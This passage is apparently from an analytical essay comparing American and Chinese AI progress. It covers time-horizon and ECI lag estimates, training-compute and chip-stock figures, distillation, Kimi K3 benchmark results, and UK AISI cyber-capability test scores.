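In the last row, with the growth rates above, the follower advances along the leader's path at 55% of the leader's speed, so its lag grows by more than five months every year. After four years it is almost 22 months behind, but it will still close the gap on any fixed test if it keeps improving for long enough.

Fogelson and colleagues applied their model to METR's horizons, assuming that both developers were level at GPT-4 in March 2023 and using the old seven-month doubling time. With their constants, the gap in success on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points in the second half of 2026. On four-hour tasks, it keeps growing until around the start of 2028. They call these stylised estimates rather than forecasts, but the results show that a strategist could see the gap widen for years on a test where, in theory, it must eventually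 close.

Chinese developers are not on fixed budgets, but the theorems require only that both sides' effective compute grows exponentially and that the leader's grows faster. Whether that describes the two countries is an empirical question. The analysis also assumes that better algorithms reach everyone. If American laboratories keep theirs secret, the follower catches up more slowly. Fogelson and colleagues argue that the follower still catches up in the long run unless shared progress stops completely. That is true, but it is little help to a government planning for the next three years.

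### Two indexes, two Chinese futures

Fogelson and colleagues point out that the US–China gap could grow on one metric while shrinking on a similar one, and that choosing between the metrics means deciding how much each gain in ability is worth. scaling01 found two such metrics in July 2026. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines benchmark scores on a scale from 0 to 100, the fitted trends showed Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027. On the ECI, which has no ceiling, the trends never crossed.

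The ceiling can't account for the whole disagreement, because it explains only why a gap closes, not why the follower would go on to overtake. Even after scaling01 stretched the Artificial Analysis scores to remove the compression near the top, Moonshot and Z.ai still had faster bursts of progress than the American laboratories. The choice of tests probably matters too, since software agents and short coding problems made up 58% of the index, and developers can train directly for such work.

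### When the pace changes

Progress has already sped up at least once, and may have done so again. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, measured on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

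When the leader speeds up, a constant lag in months produces a larger ratio between the two horizons. In the illustrative pair, the leader's horizon is 4 hours and the follower's is 1 hour. If the leader's doubling time falls from four months to two, and the follower keeps repeating what the leader did eight months earlier, then after eight months the leader reaches 64 hours and the follower 4. The lag is still eight months, but the ratio has risen from 4 to 16. With a speed-up of 1.3 times, the ratio would settle at about 6, and with a speed-up of 3 times, it would settle at 64. METR's interval for Anthropic includes both speed-ups.

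Now suppose that both countries speed up on the same day and their horizons still double together, so the ratio stays at 4. Four months later the leader is at 16 hours and the follower is at 4, a level the leader reached four months before. The lag has halved, and newspapers would report that China had closed half the gap, although its models' horizons were still a quarter as long as the American ones.

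Which of these is closer to the truth depends on where the speed-up comes from. Published methods and cheaper chips would help both countries at about the same time. Unreleased models that help with a laboratory's own research would give the leader the speed-up first, and perhaps let it keep that advantage. Growth could also accelerate further. METR (2026) sees a good argument that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, since AGI would have an infinite horizon, but has little data on how that would happen. If they did, the ratio of the leader's horizon to the follower's would keep rising even if the lag stayed constant.

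If the follower's time horizon takes longer to double than the leader's, the lag grows. Suppose the leader's horizon doubles every four months and the follower's every six. After a year, their horizons are 32 hours and 4 hours, and the lag has grown from 8 months to 12. After two years, the horizons are 256 hours and 16 hours, and the lag is 16 months. Meanwhile, the gap on one-hour tasks shrinks from 38 points to 11 after the first year and 2 after the second. Anyone who tracked only those tasks would see China steadily approaching parity while the lag doubled.

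The backward-looking and forward-looking lags also differ. At the start, the follower is where the leader was eight months ago, but it needs a year to reach the leader's present level, because that takes two doublings of six months each. If the bank from the previous case faced a follower like this one, it should add 50% to any published lag.

Evidence on whether Chinese models improve more slowly is mixed. In July, scaling01 estimated that Z.ai was gaining 16.2 ECI points a year and Moonshot 13.8, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI. Anthropic was gaining 18.1, or 25 with its restricted Mythos Preview model included. Apart from Anthropic's lead, rates differed as much between companies in one country as between the two countries.

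### Which scale for which aim

Months are the right unit for a danger threshold. Suppose a model becomes able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon once it passes some fixed level of ability. The danger then depends mainly on when the follower passes that level, and the leader's further progress does little to reduce it. Fogelson and colleagues therefore conclude that where ability past a fixed point adds little, export controls on chips delay a rival but don't stop it. A delay can still be worth having if defenders use the time. Like the bank, a government would need to know the forward-looking lag in the dangerous skill itself. Some dangers have no such threshold. For example, the number of targets a hacker can attack, or how fast the hacker adapts to a defender, can keep increasing.

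A contest between rivals calls for a relative measure. In the standard model of games, a player with strength γ₁ beats one with strength γ₂ with probability γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂). If strength in some contest were proportional to time horizon, which is a large assumption, the leader in the constant-lag example would win 80% of the time both today and a year later. Neither the 24-hour difference nor the near-tie on one-hour tasks would affect the odds. In chess, any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so the gap between engines makes no difference against people, but the stronger engine still wins when two engines play each other. A small lead matters even more if a government gives its whole contract to the best model, because the leader gets everything. In cyber conflict, attack and defence may depend on different skills, in which case no single ratio would predict the winner.

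Economic value is the hardest of the three because it depends on the buyer. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI agents. One has to check the code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each stretch of work. Because the success rate can't exceed 100%, this engineer will eventually see little difference between an expensive frontier model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project, so every doubling of the horizon is worth paying for. An economy contains both kinds of buyer, and nobody has measured the proportions.

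Hours on METR's tasks also differ from hours of ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from ECI scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison exaggerates any error in METR's chart, because METR didn't measure the inferred horizons and the companies' tasks were messier than METR's. But it is still a good reason not to treat a 24-hour difference between two models' horizons as 24 hours of extra output. The ratio between the US and Chinese horizons would stay the same if messy work shortened both by the same factor, but nobody has tested whether it does.

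Buyers' needs may also determine which of the two mathematical cases applies. Developers can keep increasing their compute exponentially only while revenue keeps up, which is why Fogelson and colleagues call revenue a singularly important measure. If most customers are like the first engineer, they will stop paying extra for the best model. The leader's revenue could then no longer support its faster growth in compute, and the follower would catch up even on measures that have no ceiling.

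## DeepSeek and Kimi K2: a large compute gap and a small model gap

American developers spend far more on compute than their Chinese rivals, but their models are only somewhat better. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, is a useful case for studying why, because outsiders have estimated both its training compute and its ability. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, nearly 16 times as much. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.6 on the ECI, and GPT-5 scored 150. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, that difference is about four months of progress.

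| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 21 | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
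| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

Analysts can estimate an open-weight model's training compute fairly well by multiplying the number of parameters it uses per token by the number of tokens in its training data, then by six. OpenAI and xAI don't publish those numbers for their closed models, so Epoch classes its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative.

Grok 4 is the oddest entry in the table. If Epoch is right, xAI used about 120 times as much compute as Moonshot for a model that scored less than two points higher, and still below GPT-5. Epoch thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b took slightly more compute than Kimi K2 Thinking and scored about five points lower, though OpenAI had little reason to release its best work openly. Compute matters a lot over several years, but it is a poor guide to which of two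 companies has the better model in a given month.

### Turning compute into months

Extra compute has roughly logarithmic returns. Each doubling adds about the same amount to a model's score, so going from 100 units to 200 helps about as much as going from 1 to 2. A common explanation is that a model learns frequent patterns from a few examples but needs vastly more examples to learn rare ones. Researchers have observed this relationship but not proved it, and it holds best on scales without a ceiling, such as the ECI.

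Compute alone can't explain the results in the table, since Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-4 by almost 20 points with a fifth of the calculations. Effective compute also accounts for better methods. If a new method lets a developer reach the same score with a third of the calculations, the developer's effective compute triples, even if it buys no more chips.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute used for the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. For algorithms, EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* cites an Epoch estimate that efficiency doubles every eight months, or nearly triples each year. In round numbers, effective compute at the frontier grows 4 × 3 = 12 times a year. The time the leader takes to multiply its effective compute by 16 is therefore

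t = ln 16 / ln 12 ≈ 1.12 years, or about 13 months.

A follower with the same methods and a sixteenth of the compute should therefore be where the leader was 13 months ago. This lag doesn't depend much on the speed of algorithmic progress. Epoch's 95% interval for the doubling time is 5 to 14 months, which gives a lag of 11 to 17 months. Slower growth in compute makes more difference. By Epoch's figures, GPT-5 used only about three times as much compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 29 months earlier. At that pace, a 16-fold deficit would mean a lag of 21 months.

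These lags are all backward-looking. A developer that kept its compute at Moonshot's level and improved only its methods would need about two and a half years to match GPT-5.

If a 12-fold rise in effective compute adds 14 ECI points, each doubling adds about 3.9, so a 16-fold compute advantage should have put GPT-5 almost 16 points ahead of Kimi K2. It was only 4.4 points ahead, which corresponds to 2.2 times as much effective compute. Moonshot apparently used its compute about seven times as efficiently as OpenAI did.

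### Where a factor of seven could come from

Published methods, the most obvious explanation for the small model gap, explain less of it than it seems. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with a tenth of the compute stay competitive. Its best example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Several other developers had their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Developers can also copy a method when its inventor discloses little. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structures, within seven months.

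But American laboratories read Chinese papers too, and a method that both sides use raises both sides' effective compute and leaves the ratio between them at 16. Epoch also notes that some inventions save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, which favours the richer developer. A follower does gain time by copying. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking three months after GPT-5, and three months of algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by about 1.3.

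Efficient designs raise the same problem. DeepSeek's models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. DeepSeek also developed a way to compress the model's working memory of earlier text (multi-head latent attention) and a less compute-intensive form of trial-and-error training (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several answers to the same question instead of using a second model to judge them. These methods do reduce the computing resources needed, and a shortage of chips gave DeepSeek a strong reason to look for them. But DeepSeek published them, so American companies could use them too.

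DeepSeek's efficiency is well documented, but the $5.6 million often cited as the cost of training R1, its first reasoning model, covers only the final training run of V3, the model it turned into R1. The figure comes from DeepSeek's report on V3 and excludes salaries and earlier experiments. The World Economic Forum (2025) nevertheless repeated the claim that DeepSeek had trained R1 for that sum on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips. It also noted that Chinese firms, including High-Flyer, the company behind DeepSeek, had stockpiled tens of thousands of Nvidia's A100 chips before the export rules took effect. Comparing compute is fairer, and Epoch puts R1's at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and o1's, very tentatively, at ten times that.

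DeepSeek's next year is more revealing because its training compute hardly changed. In an earlier edition of Epoch AI's table, R1 scored 139.3 in January 2025 and V3.2 scored 144.6 in December. That is a rate of about six points a year, which is what a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms should produce. DeepSeek was keeping up with the general rate of algorithmic progress, but it would have had to beat that rate to close a compute gap through better algorithms alone.

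Distillation is different because it helps mainly the follower. The leader has no stronger model to learn from. When DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's outputs, they reached R1's neighbourhood with several times less compute on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and with orders of magnitude less on a mathematics test. The gains shrink with the size of the student:

| Model | Active parameters | Mathematics (MATH) | Science (GPQA Diamond) |
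|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97% | 72% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94% | 62% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 93% | 49% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 84% | 34% |

Distillation transfers mathematical ability much better than broad scientific knowledge, so an estimate based on mathematics alone would greatly overstate how much compute it saves. On a wider range of tests, Epoch found that the open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers also made improvements unrelated to distillation, so sixfold is an upper bound on the saving from distillation. Epoch's guess, which it calls weak, is that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold but less than tenfold.

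The DeepSeek researchers who feared a nine-month lag expected that losing distillation would add three to six months to it, which corresponds to a factor of 1.9 to 3.5 at 12-fold yearly growth. This roughly agrees with the previous estimate, which rests on quite different evidence. Getting enough data is not a great obstacle. Developers can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of the same practice.

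Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, gives distillation less weight. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he calls it "not a panacea" and expects restrictions on it won't decide the balance of capabilities. He is right that copying answers can't replace large-scale trial-and-error training, which a company has to run for itself. But a loss of three to six months would roughly double DeepSeek's lag, and its researchers are better placed than outsiders to know how much they depend on distillation.

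Some of the factor of seven may not reflect a difference in ability. Lambert thinks Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than comparable American ones, because good scores bring them funding and users. *The best Chinese LLMs offer* compared models' results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of a test that people found equally hard. Western models lost 10% of their score on the newer questions, and Chinese models lost 21%. A difference of that size would appear by chance about 9% of the time, so it is suggestive at best. The comparison of secret and public tests described at the start also suggests this, since open models were about four months further behind when the questions were secret, equivalent to a factor of 2.3.

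The compute and score estimates are also uncertain. If OpenAI used a third of the compute that Epoch estimates, the compute ratio falls from 16 to 5 and the expected lag from 13 months to 8. If it used three times Epoch's estimate, the expected lag rises to 19 months. Epoch's score intervals run from 142 to 152 for Kimi K2 Thinking and from 146 to 158 for GPT-5, and V3.2's score rose by almost two points between editions of the table.

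Smuggled and rented chips explain how Chinese companies had enough computing power for their training runs and the experiments that preceded them. They don't help explain the factor of seven, because a calculation counts the same wherever the chip came from. Similarly, OpenAI's training runs aren't larger because it also uses computing power for experiments and users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power in 2025 about evenly between research and serving its roughly one billion users, and at most laboratories experiments use more compute than final training runs. Serving so many people may also have affected GPT-5's capability indirectly, since OpenAI had good reason to make the model cheap to run rather than as capable as its training budget allowed.

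Multiplying the factors for the later release date (1.3), distillation (1.9 to 3.5) and effort aimed at benchmarks (1 to 2.3) gives between 2.5 and 10. The last two overlap, because distilled models often do better on benchmarks than in general use. Even so, the range includes seven, so these three factors could explain the gap even if the estimate of GPT-5's compute is right. The explanation doesn't require a secret Chinese breakthrough, or that compute has stopped mattering. Distillation probably contributed the most, and GPT-5's compute is uncertain enough that the true factor could easily be three or fifteen.

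### One training run and a national stock

A single training run uses a small share of a country's computing power. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that during training. At that rate, Moonshot's run would have needed about 4,000 H100s for a month, and OpenAI's about 64,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China can use the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s. A run the size of GPT-5's would use a little over 2% of that for a month, if one company could get enough good chips in one place.

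ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reached its figure by adding up every route by which Chinese organisations had obtained AI chips:

| Route | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
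| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second estimate for ChinaTalk, derived from the compute China would need to train and run its models, came to nearly the same total. The agreement is encouraging, though both estimates have wide margins of error. Legal purchases are fairly easy to count from financial filings, but rented chips are much harder to count because cloud companies don't disclose how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

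Estimates of smuggling are also mostly guesswork, although there is more evidence to base them on. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) started from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that smugglers diverted nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch then guessed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling comes to light, and combined the result with a separate estimate based on the number of black-market sellers and their typical volumes. Its median was 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade statistics also suggest that the flow is large. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

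The latest estimate of the national ratio, from the same collection, is about seven to one. In October 2026 Epoch traced the world's AI chips using customs records and production data and found that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself.

China's share of the world's AI compute depends on whether chips are counted by owner or by user. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Smuggling adds about 3 percentage points and renting about 5, which brings the share China can use to 13%. If the United States has 72% of a world total of 20 million H100 equivalents, it has about five times as much compute as China can use, or between three and eight times as much using ChinaTalk's range for China. These ratios combine estimates from different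 months and count some rented chips for both countries. In a note on AI infrastructure, the Federal Reserve (2026) treated its Chinese data as a lower bound because many facilities go unreported.

The best current figures are therefore seven to one for chips located in each country and about five to one for chips each country's organisations can use. Neither ratio belongs in the formula for training compute, because Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. AI compute also runs recommendation systems, smaller models and cloud customers' own projects.

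### Heim's argument, a year and a half later

In the spring of 2025, Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, and argued that this would matter less than people feared. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he compared chips with production lines. A company with few lines can still make one excellent product, but not many of them, and it can't try out many new designs at once.

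Heim reasoned that export controls affect a single training run much less than a whole industry, because American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. The rest determines how many copies of a model can run, how many experiments researchers can try, how many companies can compete at the frontier, and how widely firms and households can use AI. If each copy works like a remote employee, a country with ten times the compute can employ ten times as many. In Heim's own chart, the United States had 77% of total compute capacity and China had 12%, a ratio of about six to one rather than ten to one.

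Events have supported parts of this. Chinese models came close to American ones, though Epoch still finds a lag of several months. On experiments, half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 was about 850,000 H100 equivalents, or 30% of what ChinaTalk estimates all of China could use. Revenue is a rough measure of deployment. Epoch found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. Chinese prices are lower, so the gap in use is smaller than the gap in revenue.

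Heim's expectation that scarce compute would limit the number of Chinese companies near the frontier has been less accurate. In April 2026 the best models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai were within two ECI points of one another, and all scored about as well as GPT-5. If training a competitive model takes a few thousand chips for a month, only a very severe shortage would reduce the number of companies that can train one.

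The number of AI workers also depends on how much compute each one needs. If the United States has seven times as many chips as China but its preferred models use twice as much compute per task as China's, it can do only three and a half times as many tasks. Counting chips in H100 equivalents complicates the comparison further, because the unit measures arithmetic, while running a model depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip with weak arithmetic and fast memory. ChinaTalk counts them as 224,000 H100 equivalents but says an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at serving users. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A ratio in H100 equivalents may therefore be fairly inaccurate for the purpose Heim cared about most.

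Open-weight models raise a different problem. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, complains that American chips and cloud services give Chinese models a platform to spread. Whether this counts against Heim depends on the goal. An American company that runs Kimi on American chips still gets the work done, so the compute adds to American output no matter who trained the model. But if a government wants other countries to depend on American models, the same chips are helping a competitor. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rated China level with the G7 countries and their partners in models, but well behind in chips and cloud services. A country with that hardware advantage can still lose customers for its models.

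How compute is divided among projects also matters. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project forecasters who wrote the AI 2027 scenario, argues that progress depends on how much compute a single project controls. It estimated that OpenAI had 5–10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%. China's total of 2.8 million H100 equivalents exceeds the 1.7 million OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so a Chinese government that pooled its companies' chips could in principle devote more compute to research than any one American laboratory. In practice, it would have to take the chips from companies that use them to serve customers, and more than a third of the chips are in other countries.

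### Will the gap widen after a delay?

Many analysts expect the compute gap to show up in the models later. Companies need time to install new chips, then months to train a model and more months to test it. A large American chip order in 2026 may not affect a released model until 2027. Heim expected export controls to have more effect as training runs grew, since matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's best and require more electricity and harder engineering.

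The spending gap is also large. Brookings contrasts Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion in AI over three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 alone. Epoch finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, 60% of all the AI compute ever sold was sold in the past twelve months, so a country that falls behind in purchases soon falls behind in total compute.

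China's position is also vulnerable because over half of the compute in ChinaTalk's count is smuggled or rented, and Washington is trying to close both routes. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader objected that this delay hardly matters, which seems right because the chips in a training run need fast links to each other rather than to the engineers in Beijing. Moonshot expected its releases to slow down without overseas computing, which suggests that it uses rented chips to develop models. Epoch AI found that developers had trained more than 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware.

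According to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Z.ai, said the gap between American and Chinese models "may in fact be widening" because American companies hold many models they haven't released. Anthropic argues that tighter chip controls and an end to distillation could give democracies a large lead by 2028. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both policies, while Tang has no obvious reason to play down Chinese models, except perhaps to win more support for them.

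Published scores don't yet show the change. Lambert wrote in mid-2026 that he was surprised the best closed models had not pulled further ahead of open ones since the second half of 2025, given the differences in compute. He still expects them to, because closed developers can learn from the work that millions of users bring to their coding agents. He also thinks Chinese laboratories may run short of money first, which would affect their models three to nine months later. Epoch thinks the overall compute gap has probably not changed much, which would explain why the gap in ability hasn't either.

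Converting compute to time helps explain Lambert's surprise. If the ratio of training compute doubled from 16 to 32 and nothing else changed, the expected lag would grow by only ln 2 / ln 12 of a year, or just over three months. Since 2023 the measured lag has varied between 4 and 14 months, mostly because of when each side released its models. The United States could therefore double its advantage in training compute without a detectable change in the scores for several releases.

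## Kimi K3: comparing countries or comparing release policies

For a few days in July 2026, it seemed to many people that the American lead had vanished despite the extra compute. On 16 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, by far the largest open-weight model yet at 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). K3 had also finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's general text ranking, and it cost 40% less.

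K3 is a strong model, but it is Chinese and open while Fable 5 is American and closed, so comparing them mixes a difference between countries with a difference in release policy. Most published estimates of the lag have the same problem. Readers of the Tom's Hardware headline about a four-month lag couldn't tell whether it reflected what Chinese companies can build or what American companies are unwilling to release openly.

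### How far behind was K3?

Estimates of K3's lag ranged from about five weeks to 11 months:

| Measure | Counted from | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Releases of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | First closed model at K3's level | 3.1 |
| Preliminary ECI estimate | Releases of GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4.4–5.3 |
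| Forecast for matching Claude Mythos Preview on the ECI | Launch of Mythos Preview | 8.6–11 |

The second figure is Raschka's and the others are scaling01's. The first is the time from two American releases to K3's. K3 scored between Opus 4.8, released 49 days before it, and Fable 5, released 37 days before it. Raschka used an index meant for comparing models over several years and counted back from the day K3's weights became public. If Moonshot kept to its schedule, Raschka's 95 days go back to 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and include the 11-day wait for K3's weights.

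On the ECI, scaling01 gave K3 a preliminary score of 155.5, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. That put it about level with GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI had released in early February. By Epoch AI's scores, American models reached the low end of that interval in December 2025 and the high end in late April 2026, so the lag could have been anything from under three months to about seven.

The two kinds of index disagree largely because they test different things. scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as a measure of everyday usefulness, and K3 is very useful for everyday coding. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. Moonshot's list of 35 benchmarks also suited K3, since 24 tested vision or work as an agent and none tested hacking, biology or chemistry. Even so, K3 beat Fable 5 on only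 12 of the 35, though it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Opus 4.8 on 30.

In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to the benchmarks in a way that hurt its general ability. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis had a similar experience. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), they reported that K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their own selection of agent benchmarks, but that they preferred Fable for their daily work. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

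The forecast in the last row needs more care because it counts from 7 April, when Anthropic launched Mythos Preview for selected organisations. scaling01 converted Anthropic's figures into an ECI score of 161 for that model, then extended the Chinese trends until they reached that score. Moonshot's trend reached 161 on 23 December 2026, Z.ai's on 31 December and the trend for Chinese models as a whole in March 2027. K3 appeared more than three months after the Mythos Preview launch, so the projected wait from then was between five and eight months.

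Moonshot may have beaten that forecast. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and Raschka found that it matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index. Fable 5.1 has an ECI score of 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the two models also match on the ECI, a Chinese model passed 161 six and a half months after Mythos Preview, at the earliest end of scaling01's ranges.

It probably doesn't hold, since K3 did much better on Artificial Analysis's indexes than on the ECI. Another reason for doubt is that models can tie on the Intelligence Index but differ clearly on the ECI, as two American models did that autumn. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported an Intelligence Index score of 55 for K3.1 Pro and 53 for both Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Yet *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) explained that Epoch's researchers put the probability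 that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1 at 99%.

### The hacking tests

A week after the announcement, UK AISI and CAISI published results from two joint tests of K3's hacking ability. In one, models had to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In the other, they had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

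| Result | Leading American models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench (browser flaws) | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Most severe outcome reached | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 28.5 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

K3 completed the network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times. The network had no active defenders, so these results overstate what any of the models would achieve against a well-run company.

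These scores can't be converted into a time lag. Shen (2026) pointed out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the American models are unnamed, so outsiders can't look up their release dates. The gap is still far larger than the Arena rankings suggest. The Decoder proposed distillation as the reason. Anthropic's public services block advanced hacking requests, so a developer that trained on Claude's answers would pick up its coding skills but few of its hacking skills.

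If so, the obstacle didn't last long. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 by late August. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could build complete attacks without human help, which Mythos Preview had been the first to do in April. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about a cheap open rival, but Epoch AI reached a compatible result. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in mid-October that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, close to the launch of Mythos Preview.

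In July, before testing K3, Britain's AI Security Institute had published its own estimate that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* based this estimate on comparisons across 70 short tasks and simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro like Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the network described above, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

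Other estimates from the institute suggest a less dramatic change. In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to put the general lag of open models at four to eight months. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior official at the institute, spoke of five to seven months in June 2026. Epoch's figure for October isn't evidence that the gap has widened again, because it comes from different tests and GLM-5.3 was at least eight weeks old by then. The lag was probably nearer to five months when Z.ai released the model.

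The size of the lag depends as much on the skill tested as on the date. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months for general ability and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

### Separating country from release policy

None of the British or Epoch figures in the previous paragraphs is strictly about China. They compare open models with closed ones, and the best open models happened to be Chinese. Sorting models by country and by release policy makes it possible to look at one difference at a time:

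| Date and scale | Country | Leading closed model | Leading open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026, ECI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro (23 April 2026): 159.4 | gpt-oss-120b (5 August 2025): 140.8 |
| April 2026, ECI | China | Qwen 3.6 Plus (31 March 2026): 149.1 | Kimi K2.6 (20 April 2026): 151.6 |
| December 2026, Progress Index | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November 2026): 368 | Amazon Ergo (1 December 2026): 323 |
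| December 2026, Progress Index | China | No score in Raschka's comparison | Kimi K3.1 Pro (4 November 2026): 337 |

The April scores come from Epoch AI and the December scores from Raschka, and the two scales aren't comparable. Some of the April entries are also debatable. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max Preview scored 150.2, one point more than Qwen 3.6 Plus, but Epoch doesn't record how customers get access to it. Epoch also had no score for Gemma 4, Google's newer open model.

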